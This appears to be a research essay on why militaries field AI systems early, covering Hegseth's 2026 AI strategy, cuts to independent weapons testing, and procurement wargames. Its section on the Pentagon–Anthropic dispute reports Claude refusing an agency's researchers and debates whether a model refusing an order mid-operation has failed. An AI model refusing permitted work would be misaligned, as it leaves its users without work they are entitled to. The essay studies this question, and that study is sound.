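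People who know little about a technology can also be too confident about it, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, applies this finding to military AI in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, citing experiments in which young teachers and inexperienced investors showed the effect strongly when they used AI. The experiments didn't involve weapons purchases, but a procurement official who has never worked with ML has the same difficulty noticing what a demonstration leaves out.

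Suppliers also influence what a ministry thinks it needs. Goussac and Boulanin describe how technology companies have promoted AI as the answer to a shortage of "bandwidth", meaning that modern sensors collect far more data than human analysts can read. The shortage is real, but these companies also sell the AI meant to address it. In 2024 Palantir and Anduril, two of the newer American defence companies, began to form a consortium to compete with the established contractors. Both also told a British parliamentary committee that companies measure AI product timelines in weeks or months. They complain that procurement is slow, and people throughout the field have long agreed that it is too bureaucratic. But companies that make money from faster buying have little reason to examine which problems a slower process might have caught.

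Outsiders cannot always see how much influence suppliers have. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend future military capabilities. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued over the project's secrecy. The lawsuit is unresolved, but in November a federal judge called the project's activities "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records (IBTimes UK, *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, 2026). MITRE, the non-profit corporation that runs the project, says taking part gives a company no advantage in winning contracts.

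### How the Pentagon rewards speed

Careers and budgets can push towards early fielding without anyone saying so, but Hegseth put the incentives in writing. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). It requires:

- monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects deploy their products;
- a ranking of other AI projects by speed and impact;
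- funding decisions based mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions;
- a funding review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI;
- deployment of the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, as a "primary procurement criterion".

A manager can do well on nearly all of these measures by fielding something quickly. The measure of mission impact might pick up failures, if somebody records them. No measure covers faults found before fielding, so a manager who delays a project to fix one will look slow.

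The 30-day rule also leaves little time for trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a hundred uses, a tester needs about 300 consecutive trials without a failure. A new model can behave differently from the old one, so a strict tester would restart the count after each update. Finishing within 30 days would then take ten trials a day, which is easy for software that summarises reports but very hard for software that helps direct a fleet.

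Hegseth requires officials to eliminate "blockers" that delay fielding, and his list of possible blockers includes testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Congress's testing laws therefore still apply, but the department's own rules now offer less protection.

### What each service wants

Officials in different services may want different machines. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and the political scientist Julia Macdonald argue that beliefs about technology and war, including each service's idea of its own role, helped determine which uncrewed systems the United States acquired.

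The Navy's X-47B may be an example. In 2013 this experimental jet landed on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. The Navy had planned to follow it with an uncrewed aircraft for reconnaissance and strikes, but in 2016 it chose instead to develop an uncrewed tanker, later named the MQ-25, to refuel crewed fighters. Naval aviators may have found a tanker easier to accept than an aircraft that competed for their jobs. The tanker also met a practical need, because the Navy's fighters were spending many of their flights refuelling one another.

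If beliefs did affect that choice, they made the Navy more cautious. So service loyalties don't always favour early buying, but they probably make scrutiny uneven. The people who perform a service's central task will ask hard questions about a system that threatens their role, but may ask fewer about one that helps them. Much military ML helps commanders without replacing them, by sorting images, drafting plans and suggesting targets.

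### How Ukraine, the United States and Britain bought faster

Procurement rules developed around hardware that changes slowly. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. By the 1980s, software engineers had recognised that a fixed sequence of requirements, development and delivery worked badly for complex programs. Goussac and Boulanin attribute the recent hurry to competition between the United States and China, lessons from wars such as those in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, and lobbying by industry.

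| Country | What changed | Target for speed | What happened to checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Military units buy directly from an online catalogue of over 1,000 products | No general deadline reported | Products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public |
| United States | The Replicator programme of 2023 used a contracting route outside the usual federal acquisition rules | Thousands of cheap autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months, where a purchase usually takes several years | Existing rules on autonomous weapons still applied, but it is unclear how officials fitted them into the shorter schedule |
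| United Kingdom | A procurement model of 2024 lets forces field a basic version and improve it | At most five years for equipment and three for digital programmes | Experts challenge the assumptions behind a programme at its start |

Ukraine had the most urgent reason to buy early. It was short of tanks and artillery and used cheap drones to compensate. When Russian jamming cut the radio links, it turned to drones that could complete part of an attack on their own. At first it relied mostly on foreign products, either bought or donated. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1, an agency that connects soldiers, engineers and investors, and two years later it opened the online market. A brigade can now choose what it needs without waiting for a central office to compare the options. It therefore has to judge sellers' claims largely by itself, although it will find out within days whether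 a drone works. The government has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence.

The United States has been trying to buy commercial technology faster for more than a decade. In 2015 the Pentagon opened an office to deal directly with Silicon Valley, and that office later ran the contracting for Replicator. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons continued to require realistic testing and approval by senior officials. Goussac and Boulanin could not tell from public documents how the department reconciled these requirements with Replicator's deadline of two years or less.

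Britain shortened its timetable but also added checks. Each military command now has a senior officer accountable for the responsible use of AI. The government's defence laboratory has a stronger role in assessing suppliers' offers, and in November 2025 the Ministry of Defence began a pilot of a shared platform for testing models against its own benchmarks. These measures address the information problem directly, if the ministry lets a bad result stop a purchase.

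Most of the figures for speed are targets. Goussac and Boulanin show that governments are willing to change the rules for the sake of speed, but do not measure how much sooner working systems arrived in any of the three countries or how many more faults they had.

### Cuts to independent testing

American law gives the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the job of resisting premature purchases. Congress created the office because it believed that neither legislators nor the Pentagon knew how well expensive weapons worked. CBS News reports that no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval.

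In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end all contractor support within seven days. He called some of its work redundant and an obstacle to deploying weapons quickly (Military Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, 2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the change could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

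A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the fall came from programmes finishing their tests, merging or ending, rather than from reduced scrutiny. Staffing recovered slightly, to 45 posts by September 2025.

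DOT&E has the least oversight of the Pentagon's fastest purchases. A route called the middle tier of acquisition lets the services skip many of the usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to monitor that route more closely, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active efforts. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires. Hegseth has defended the broader reform by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

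GAO identified a danger but did not confirm any case in which a faulty system reached troops because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, since an office with fewer testers will also find fewer faults. In August 2026 two members of Congress protested that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports online. A defence official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile the military's weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but removing the reports also keeps them from outside experts who might challenge a supplier's claims.

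### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, told the Pentagon that the model was not fit for a particular military use, and the two sides ended up in court. Anthropic had won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

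The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two written restrictions and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The company therefore knew more about the model's failures and the department knew more about its uses, so each held part of the information needed to judge the risk.

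In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", a condition that Hegseth's January strategy then extended to all contracts for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable. The objection to domestic surveillance was mostly about civil liberties, so only the objection to autonomous weapons concerned a risky system in the sense used here.

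The department objected to a company having any say in how the military uses Claude. One official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. DW reports that the Pentagon's spokesman denied wanting to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the military uses Claude than about the uses themselves.

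At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the new terms. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or might invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he formalised on 3 March.

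Two courts have since reached opposite results under two laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. The appeals court read its statute as covering any reasonable concern about reliability, even if the supplier meant no harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge replied that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic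 as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The dispute matters for procurement because a ministry with little expertise depends on suppliers to admit what their products cannot do. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the designation could discourage AI companies from setting safeguards, MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Anthropic's AI safeguards row*, in Hindustan Times, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed by February to lift their own restrictions. If a company loses business by naming a limit while its competitors keep quiet, others have a reason to stay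 quiet too.

The Pentagon's worry is also reasonable. A model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation has failed, whatever the reason, and people could die as a result. A ministry can reasonably insist on knowing in advance what a product will refuse to do. The new clause makes the law the only limit in the contract, but it does not make Claude or any other model more reliable. A use can be lawful in principle while the software is still too unreliable for it, and the Pentagon then has to identify such cases through its own tests and approvals.

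### The case for buying early

Waiting can kill people too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone resistant to jamming would save ten soldiers a month and that full trials would take a year. Waiting for the trials would mean 120 deaths that the drone could have prevented. If the untested drone has a 20 per cent chance of a fault that kills 50 people before anyone corrects it, fielding it early would cause ten deaths on average, so an army at war should field it. An army at peace would save nobody during that year unless a war began, so the same untested drone may be worth buying for Ukraine but not for Britain.

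Early fielding also produces information that trials can't. The computer scientist David Parnas made this point in the 1980s about ordinary military software, which in his experience became reliable only after engineers had repaired it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam used trucks with notes on the walls about how to fix the computers inside. The argument is stronger for ML because combat also supplies new training data. A unit that flies ten drones a day reaches the 300 uses from the earlier calculation in a month, against a real enemy who is trying to defeat the drones.

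Parnas used the same observation to argue against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned from a panel advising on its software because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Its first real use would be in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs. Engineers could not know the enemy's decoys beforehand or test the system under realistic conditions, so fielding it early would have taught them almost nothing about how it would perform in a war.

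Learning from use is therefore a reason to hurry with cheap drones but not with nuclear forces. Hegseth's strategy pushes for speed across the whole department, from office software to strike planning, regardless of how serious a failure would be.

Buying faster does not have to mean testing less. In earlier work on weapons testing, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as a product develops and keep collecting users' views. A tester who joins at the beginning can find a fault while it is still cheap to fix. This requires more testers early in a programme, but the office that oversees them now has fewer.

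### Why organisations limit automation

Lindsay tells Parnas's story in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* to argue that organisations, more than technology, determine how far military automation can go. Lindsay stresses AI's complements, meaning everything else that has to be in place before the machine is useful, whereas people usually imagine AI simply taking over a soldier's task. Cars replaced horses only after people had built roads, repair shops and petrol stations. Military AI similarly needs good data, maintenance, and staff who can tell when an output makes no sense.

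Commercial AI developed with these complements: plentiful data, many chances to practise, and laws that keep competitors from sabotaging one another. Armed forces have much less of all three in war, so success in business is a poor guide to performance in combat. Lindsay therefore expects them to use AI mostly in settings they can make orderly, and to create more procedures and administration in order to use it at all.

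A purchase can also be too early if the system works as its supplier promised but the organisation cannot yet use it safely. If a ministry buys planning software and dismisses the planners who could check its output, the same software becomes riskier to use.

Lindsay's scepticism about the technology itself has held up less well. Ukrainian drones already complete attacks without a radio link, though he joked that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be. Even so, Ukraine's success owes much to the kind of complement Lindsay describes, because Brave1 connects the soldiers who discover a fault with the engineers who can fix it. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts on the Maven targeting system, which will be another test of Lindsay's argument. If he is right, the results will depend on whether those marines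 also learn when to doubt what Maven shows them.

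## How have simulated procurement exercises been run, and what did the players buy?

Researchers can seldom tell from a real purchase why a ministry bought early, because most of the deliberation is secret and nobody can rerun the decision without the rival. A simulated procurement exercise is a structured game or workshop in which participants act as buyers and choose among military systems. It could avoid both problems, because its organisers can listen to the buyers argue and repeat the same decision under different conditions.

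Few people have used simulated procurement exercises to study ML. The exercise that did so most directly took place in 2019, and the public account is a short notice. Three related games are documented in more detail, but their designers were studying other questions, such as how the US Army should spend its modernisation budget.

### The Ditchley workshops

In autumn 2019 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, held two linked workshops with RUSI and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to explore how AI and ML were likely to affect strategic stability. The year comes from a notice in the foundation's *Recent News*, dated 10 December 2019, which places the workshops in "this autumn".

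The participants came from defence analysis and policy, the academic world and the technology sector, and they included military advisers. In one exercise they simulated how officials decide what to buy. The technologies they considered included:

- software that analyses intelligence from all sources together;
- machine vision;
- tools for planning logistics and managing equipment;
- autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons;
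- simulators for planning and training, both tactical and strategic.

The organisers concluded that people's perceptions of what ML can do, accurate or not, affect how they make decisions. They named four other influences: the technical literacy of decision-makers and their military advisers, the speed of technological change, knowledge of what private companies are developing, and how far states signal or hide their ML capabilities. They thought all of these affect the quality of decisions and so matter for near-term stability.

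The list fits the arguments about uninformed buyers and hidden capabilities, but it can't test them. The notice doesn't give the rules, the budget, the number of participants, or what they chose and why. Nor does it make clear whether the five influences emerged from the buying exercise or from the discussion around it. The workshops show what a group of informed people considered important in 2019, but not whether players bought risky systems. In *Written Evidence* on defence industrial policy, CSER separately warned Parliament about premature purchases of ML, but that document gives advice and doesn't describe the exercise.

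### Archipelagia

On 12 January 2022 the Third Nuclear Age Project, an academic project, ran a game set in a fictional region called Archipelagia. The players played senior defence procurement officials in rival states. After a briefing on their starting positions, they could choose any technologies they thought their team needed for long-term security.

Each turn covered three years, so the players faced the consequences of their purchases and could respond to their neighbours. They learned exactly what their opponents had done only in the final session. According to the Third Nuclear Age Project's *TNA Project Runs Procurement Simulation* (2022), competition was intense and the players' own decisions made the region less secure. When play ended, the designers worked out how a military crisis would unfold with the weapons the teams had bought.

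This is the pattern the two-state game predicts, in which each side buys for its own safety and both end up worse off. People outside the project can't say much more, because the public account doesn't list the purchases, explain how the designers measured security, or mention ML. According to the Third Nuclear Age Project's *Simulations*, the project uses such games to study strategic non-nuclear weapons, a category that usually includes precise conventional missiles and missile defences. Some of these may contain ML, but the players may not have bought any software whose failures they didn't understand.

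Secrecy may also explain the result. A team that cannot see its neighbour's purchases may assume the worst and buy more than it would if it could see them. Real governments learn something about each other's purchases from budgets, parades and satellite pictures. The designers would have had to run the game again with open moves to separate the effect of secrecy from that of rivalry. They had no particular reason to, because this was a closed trial to help them develop scenarios for later events.

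### What seven American teams bought

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published a much fuller account of two games that it ran in July 2019 to help the US Army's modernisation command compare investment strategies. The players at the first event were officers, policy experts, technologists, economists and academics. Those at the second were students on an advanced planning course at Marine Corps University. Jensen, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames*, describe how it worked:

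1. Each American team received a board showing the Army's modernisation priorities, with poker chips for money. The budget was a rough version of the real one.
2. The team moved chips towards the technologies it wanted, but could change any category of spending by only 10 per cent. This limit imitated the resistance of a real bureaucracy.
3. It then explained what advantage it expected over Russia and China, and how the purchases would produce it.
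4. Experts playing China and Russia drew up national plans that took the American changes into account.
5. A panel judged the moves, and everyone played a second turn. The two turns covered 2025 to 2030 and 2030 to 2035.

AI featured in the plans of six of the seven American teams. Jensen and colleagues use "narrow AI" to mean ML.

| Team | Aim | Main purchases | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 1 | Stop Russia at the borders of small allied states | Long-range missiles, air defence, cheap weapons for the Baltic states | Image recognition for long-range strikes, fully autonomous drones |
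| Washington 2 | Join existing weapons in one resilient network | Networks, cyber capabilities, command systems | A battle network that works faster than people can think |
| Washington 3 | Prepare for war and for aggression short of war | Long-range and hypersonic missiles, navigation, cyber defence | Defence of the Army's network |
| Marine Corps 1 | Overcome Russia's long-range weapons | New aircraft, air defence, networks | Coordination of aircraft and artillery |
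| Marine Corps 2 | Counter cyberattacks and other acts short of war | Cyber capabilities, links with the other services | Surveillance and command |
| Marine Corps 3 | Lead an alliance that could defeat great-power rivals | Surveillance, air defence, links with allies | One of the main investments |
| Marine Corps 4 | Resist Russian disruption and reassure NATO | 80 per cent on links with allies and 20 per cent on networks in the first turn | None named |

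After the first turn, several teams wanted to move money from personnel, operations and maintenance into research and development. They said their situation resembled the years between the world wars, when an army that fell behind would do much worse in the next battle. This is the clearest sign in these games that players bought because they feared a rival's lead. Washington's second team transferred $2.5 billion, the full 10 per cent of its operations and maintenance money, to data infrastructure.

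Several teams also thought the Army's existing forces cost too much to run and needed too much maintenance for a long, fast-moving war, so they looked for cheaper ways to find and strike targets. A team with this motive might have bought much the same software even if Russia and China had stopped buying theirs. The account doesn't show how much each motive contributed.

It is even harder to say whether the teams bought anything risky. Fully autonomous drones and a network that outpaces human thought sound risky, but Jensen and colleagues describe no rule under which a new system could malfunction, and no choice between fielding it now and testing it for longer. Players chose what to fund over five years, and the game had no trials that they could skip.

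One mistake did resemble early buying. Washington's second team spent its first turn on AI and networks and only later paid for people to operate them, which it acknowledged it should probably have done from the start. This is a small example of Lindsay's point that a machine is of little use without trained staff, although the team could correct the mistake with only a turn's delay.

### How China and Russia responded

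The China team in Washington invested in AI and drone swarms, hoping to overtake the United States, even though it noted that relying on AI and cyber weapons could cause escalation because countries had no agreed norms for using them. At Marine Corps University, the third American team similarly accepted a risk of nuclear escalation as part of its plan. Like buyers in the two-state game, these players knowingly took risks to gain an advantage, but the danger they had in mind was a rival's reaction rather than a software failure.

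The Russia teams worried most about their nuclear forces. They assumed that the new American long-range weapons could reach those forces and planned to attack the weapons early in a crisis. None of the American teams had described threatening Russia's nuclear forces as its aim. Jensen and colleagues found at both events that the threats rivals perceived were very different from the ones intended. They suggest several explanations, including the small number of experts who took part.

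Teams made some purchases to mislead their rivals or influence their spending. The first China team debated hypersonic missiles and decided that a token investment could make the United States overspend. An American team funded research on quantum computing partly to draw its rivals' money into that field. With the facilitators' permission, the Russia team at Marine Corps University presented a false plan in the first turn. The plan put three-quarters of the team's money into strategic bombers, air defences and ship-launched ballistic missiles, and included research on launching nuclear weapons autonomously from under the Arctic. The team actually spent most of its money on cheap means of disruption, including disinformation and defences against drones.

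The fourth American team then justified its next purchases partly by its rivals' investment in strategic deterrence, at least some of which the Russia team had made up. The Russia team thought its bluff had worked. Fear of a rival can therefore also lead to a bad purchase when a state hurries to answer a system that the rival never bought. Bluffing should be even easier with software.

The teams playing China and Russia bought some AI, but they mostly answered American technology with proxy forces, cyber operations, propaganda and, in China's case, infrastructure investment abroad. Jensen and colleagues had not expected this. The players reasoned that expensive weapons would achieve little against irregular fighters hiding among civilians. This is a problem for any account that treats military AI as a race, because if real rivals thought the same way, an American decision to field an untested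 system would not necessarily lead them to field one too.

The game made restraint unlikely, however. The organisers told every team to develop a strategy to gain a competitive advantage over its rivals, and gave none the task of avoiding an arms race. There was also little friction between the sides, and at the end of the first event the China, Russia and US teams were all happy with the result. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that stricter judging might have shown each team the weaknesses in its plan.

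### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has been run many more times than the other exercises, but it covers AI development in general. It grew out of role-playing sessions that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. The game now usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its resources among AI projects without knowing what the others are doing. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. New technologies depend on earlier ones, so a team has to work through a "technology tree" to reach the most powerful systems.

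*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a version of a role-playing game for eight players, including China's minister of national defence and the American secretary of defense. It was meant partly to explore how states decide whether to deploy AI for military uses. Players could do research and develop products, in public or in secret, and dice determined whether a project succeeded.

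In almost all of these games, the players kept spending everything they could on more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear or earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. Of the four exercises, this one comes closest to showing players who persist after a warning. However, Avin and colleagues had run only a few games under the new rules, and they call their findings preliminary.

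Rivalry is only one possible reason for this behaviour. Avin and colleagues also noticed that the growing number of options overwhelmed players, some of whom chose at random or took the first target that seemed good enough. They think real decision-makers might face the same problem if AI progress speeds up. Unless they ask, observers can't tell whether a player picked a dangerous technology out of fear or because the board was confusing.

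Players could also cooperate. Agreements on safety, or on limiting the most destabilising uses, helped everyone reach a good outcome and were often necessary for one. Players reached agreements more easily when they began cooperating early or recognised a shared danger, such as an unsafe technology close to completion. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar themes from 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. International agreements were a recurring theme in those games, as were doubts about whether they would hold.

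These later findings come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators, who drew on almost 200 hours of play. Facilitators may remember a dramatic race better than a dull game in which everyone was careful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, not only for research.

The table sets the four exercises side by side.

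| | Ditchley, RUSI and CSER | Archipelagia | Atlantic Council | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | A simulated procurement decision within two workshops | Turns of three years | Two turns of five years, played at two events | Turns of policy actions and AI research |
| **Players** | Defence, academic and technology specialists | People acting as senior procurement officials | Officers, officials, other experts and military students | People acting as governments and AI companies |
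| **Options** | Several kinds of military ML | Any technology the team thought it needed | Army modernisation, with changes of up to 10 per cent | AI research, products and policy |
| **Feedback from rivals** | Not public | Rivals responded, but their exact moves stayed secret until the end | Expert China and Russia teams drew up competing plans | Teams negotiated, then moved at the same time without seeing the others' choices |
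| **Result** | Five influences on decisions, but no published choices | A less secure region | AI in six of seven American plans, mostly indirect responses from rivals | Continued pursuit of advanced AI, with some agreements |
| **Role of ML** | The main subject | Not stated | One investment among many | Central, but mostly outside weapons procurement |

### Newer acquisition games

American defence organisations still use games to study procurement, but the recent ones mostly concern supply. *Wargaming for Improved Acquisition* (Reese, 2026) describes two that Reese's company helped run in 2025. In one, for the Marine Corps Logistics Command, the players prepared a region for war, moved into a crisis and then supported a long conflict. They found that the war reserves did not match what the fighting would require. The other combined a war scenario with AI models and showed that the force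 would need more sensors than planners had assumed.

Neither game tested whether a buyer would field a system before understanding its failures. Reese, who declares a commercial interest in the subject, wants the Pentagon to run many more such games every year with common scenarios and methods, because results from separately designed games are hard to compare. The four exercises here are hard to compare for the same reason. Archipelagia became less secure and the Atlantic Council's players were content at the end, but the rules differed so much that nobody can tell whether the players behaved differently.

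### Why the results are hard to interpret

Acting out a decision has an advantage over discussing it. SIPRI brought together more than 35 academics, officials and military and technical experts from 14 countries to discuss whether ML might become the focus of an arms race among nuclear-armed states. Participants in such a meeting give their opinions about what buyers would do. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices predicted decisions in conflicts very poorly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

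That research compared the groups' choices with decisions real people had already made. No one has made the same comparison for the military games, although a designer could disguise an old purchase, such as an air-defence system from the 1980s, and see whether players made the same choice as the ministry.

The groups are also small, and the organisers invited them. Six of the Atlantic Council's seven American teams included AI in their plans. Even if those teams had been a random sample of defence professionals, that result would be consistent with anywhere from 42 to over 99 per cent of such teams doing so. The teams were not randomly chosen, and those at the same event heard one another's ideas. CSER took part in the Ditchley workshops, and one of its researchers, Shahar Avin, helped to create Intelligence Rising, so agreement between the two exercises would be weaker evidence than agreement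 between unconnected ones.

Players in these games don't lose money, jobs or soldiers, and it isn't obvious in which direction this biases the results. A player with nothing at stake may gamble on an exciting technology, whereas a real official might fear being blamed for an accident. But a real official may also have left the job before the accident happens. Players in Archipelagia stayed in their posts as the years passed, which removes one of the main reasons for buying too early. None of the published rules includes a supplier who hides a product's faults.

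Designers influence the choices still more directly by setting the payoffs. In the two-state game, a sensible player buys whenever the risk is below 5 per cent. If the designer halves the penalty for an accident, the same player buys at any risk below 10 per cent. An observer might attribute the extra purchases to fear of the rival, even though only the penalty had changed.

Instructions can have a similar effect. In the early, free-form versions of Intelligence Rising, the facilitators encouraged players to choose, about one move in ten, an action they considered only 10 per cent likely. This is a good way to discover possibilities nobody has thought of, which is largely why Avin and colleagues value role-play. It also means that the number of strange or reckless moves in those games can't be used to predict how often governments will make them.

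The most serious gap is the lack of a control group. Every team in each exercise had rivals, so nobody knows what the same people would have bought without them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss Elizabeth Bartels's classification of policy games, which includes "alternative conditions" games, in which the organisers vary the setting to see how people's decisions change. Testing the rivalry explanation would require a game of this kind, but none of the four exercises was one.

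### A test of whether rivalry causes risky buying

In a fairly simple version of such a test, each team would run the procurement office of an invented state. It would decide whether to immediately field software that recognises enemy vehicles or wait for a year of trials that would find and fix any fault. The payoffs would come from the two-state game, and the real chance of a serious failure would be 8 per cent.

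The organisers would assign teams at random to one of four groups:

| | The team learns that the risk is 8 per cent | The team sees only ten trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival is holding back** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **The rival is fielding its own untested system** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

With these payoffs a team should wait in every group, because a risk of 8 per cent is above the 5 per cent threshold whatever the rival does. Ten trials without a failure shouldn't change the decision much either. After them, someone who had started by treating every risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would estimate it at 1 in 12, or just over 8 per cent.

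Any difference between the groups would therefore come from how people react. If news of a rival's purchase causes risky buying, more teams will field the software in groups 3 and 4 than in groups 1 and 2. If the main problem is misjudgment, more teams will field it in groups 2 and 4 than in groups 1 and 3. Purchases in group 1 would show how often people choose the new technology even when they know the risk and face no pressure.

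The details would matter:

- **The rival.** A script, not live opponents, should determine what the rival does, so that every team faces the same one.
- **The wording.** The instructions should ask teams to keep their state safe. Telling them to gain an advantage would build the answer into the question.
- **The estimates.** Each team should write down its estimate of the risk before it decides. If teams facing an active rival give lower estimates on the same evidence, fear is distorting their judgment as well as their choice.
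- **The stakes.** Players should receive real money according to their score, so that a failure costs them something.
- **The analysis.** The organisers should publish their predictions and method before the first session.

This would take far more teams than any of the four exercises had at one time. Suppose that 30 per cent of teams would field the software when the rival held back, and 60 per cent when it did not. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers would need about 42 teams in each row of the table. That makes 84 teams, or 336 players with four to a team. If the true difference were smaller, they would need more.

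Running 84 sessions would take a manageable amount of time if the game were short. Intelligence Rising takes four or five hours, and its creators have tried and failed to make it much shorter, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). They also find the online version less instructive. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a simpler "decision game", in which players respond to a prompt and explain their answers, takes one or two hours and works well online. At that length, the 84 sessions would take 84 to 168 hours, less than the facilitators of Intelligence Rising have already spent.

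The World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019) describes a game about nuclear conflict in which researchers track how players build up invented countries, trade, signal their intentions and attack one another. In a procurement version, researchers could likewise record every purchase and the order in which players looked at the evidence.

Serving procurement officials would be hard to recruit in such numbers. The organisers could fill most teams with students or members of the public and a smaller number with officials, much as Schwartz and Horowitz compared the public with members of Parliament. The comparison matters because roles and experience affect judgment. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 study by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people with identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played.

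Later rounds could add live rivals, which the first round lacks, to test whether one team's purchase prompts another's. The organisers could also replace half of a team's members before any failure came to light, to imitate turnover among officials. A third change would be to swap the vehicle-recognition software for a nuclear early-warning system and raise the penalty for failure from 100 to 1,000. A team that fielded the system at a known 8 per cent risk of failure would then lose 75 on average. If news of a rival's purchase still led many teams to field it, fear of the rival would be a much more convincing explanation than a close calculation of costs and benefits.

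## What reasons do real buyers give?

Until somebody runs that test, the evidence on why governments buy has to start with what their officials say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system does what people intend.

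A buyer in the two-state game also accepts some risk of an accident, but only after comparing it with the risk of waiting. Hegseth gives no figure for either risk. He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which favours early purchases even when there is no war to justify them.

### Which reasons depend on a rival

Officials usually give several reasons at once. Most of the quotations in the table below come from Hegseth's strategy, the Department of War's press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, and Cotton (2024), *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*. General Anthony Cotton then led US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

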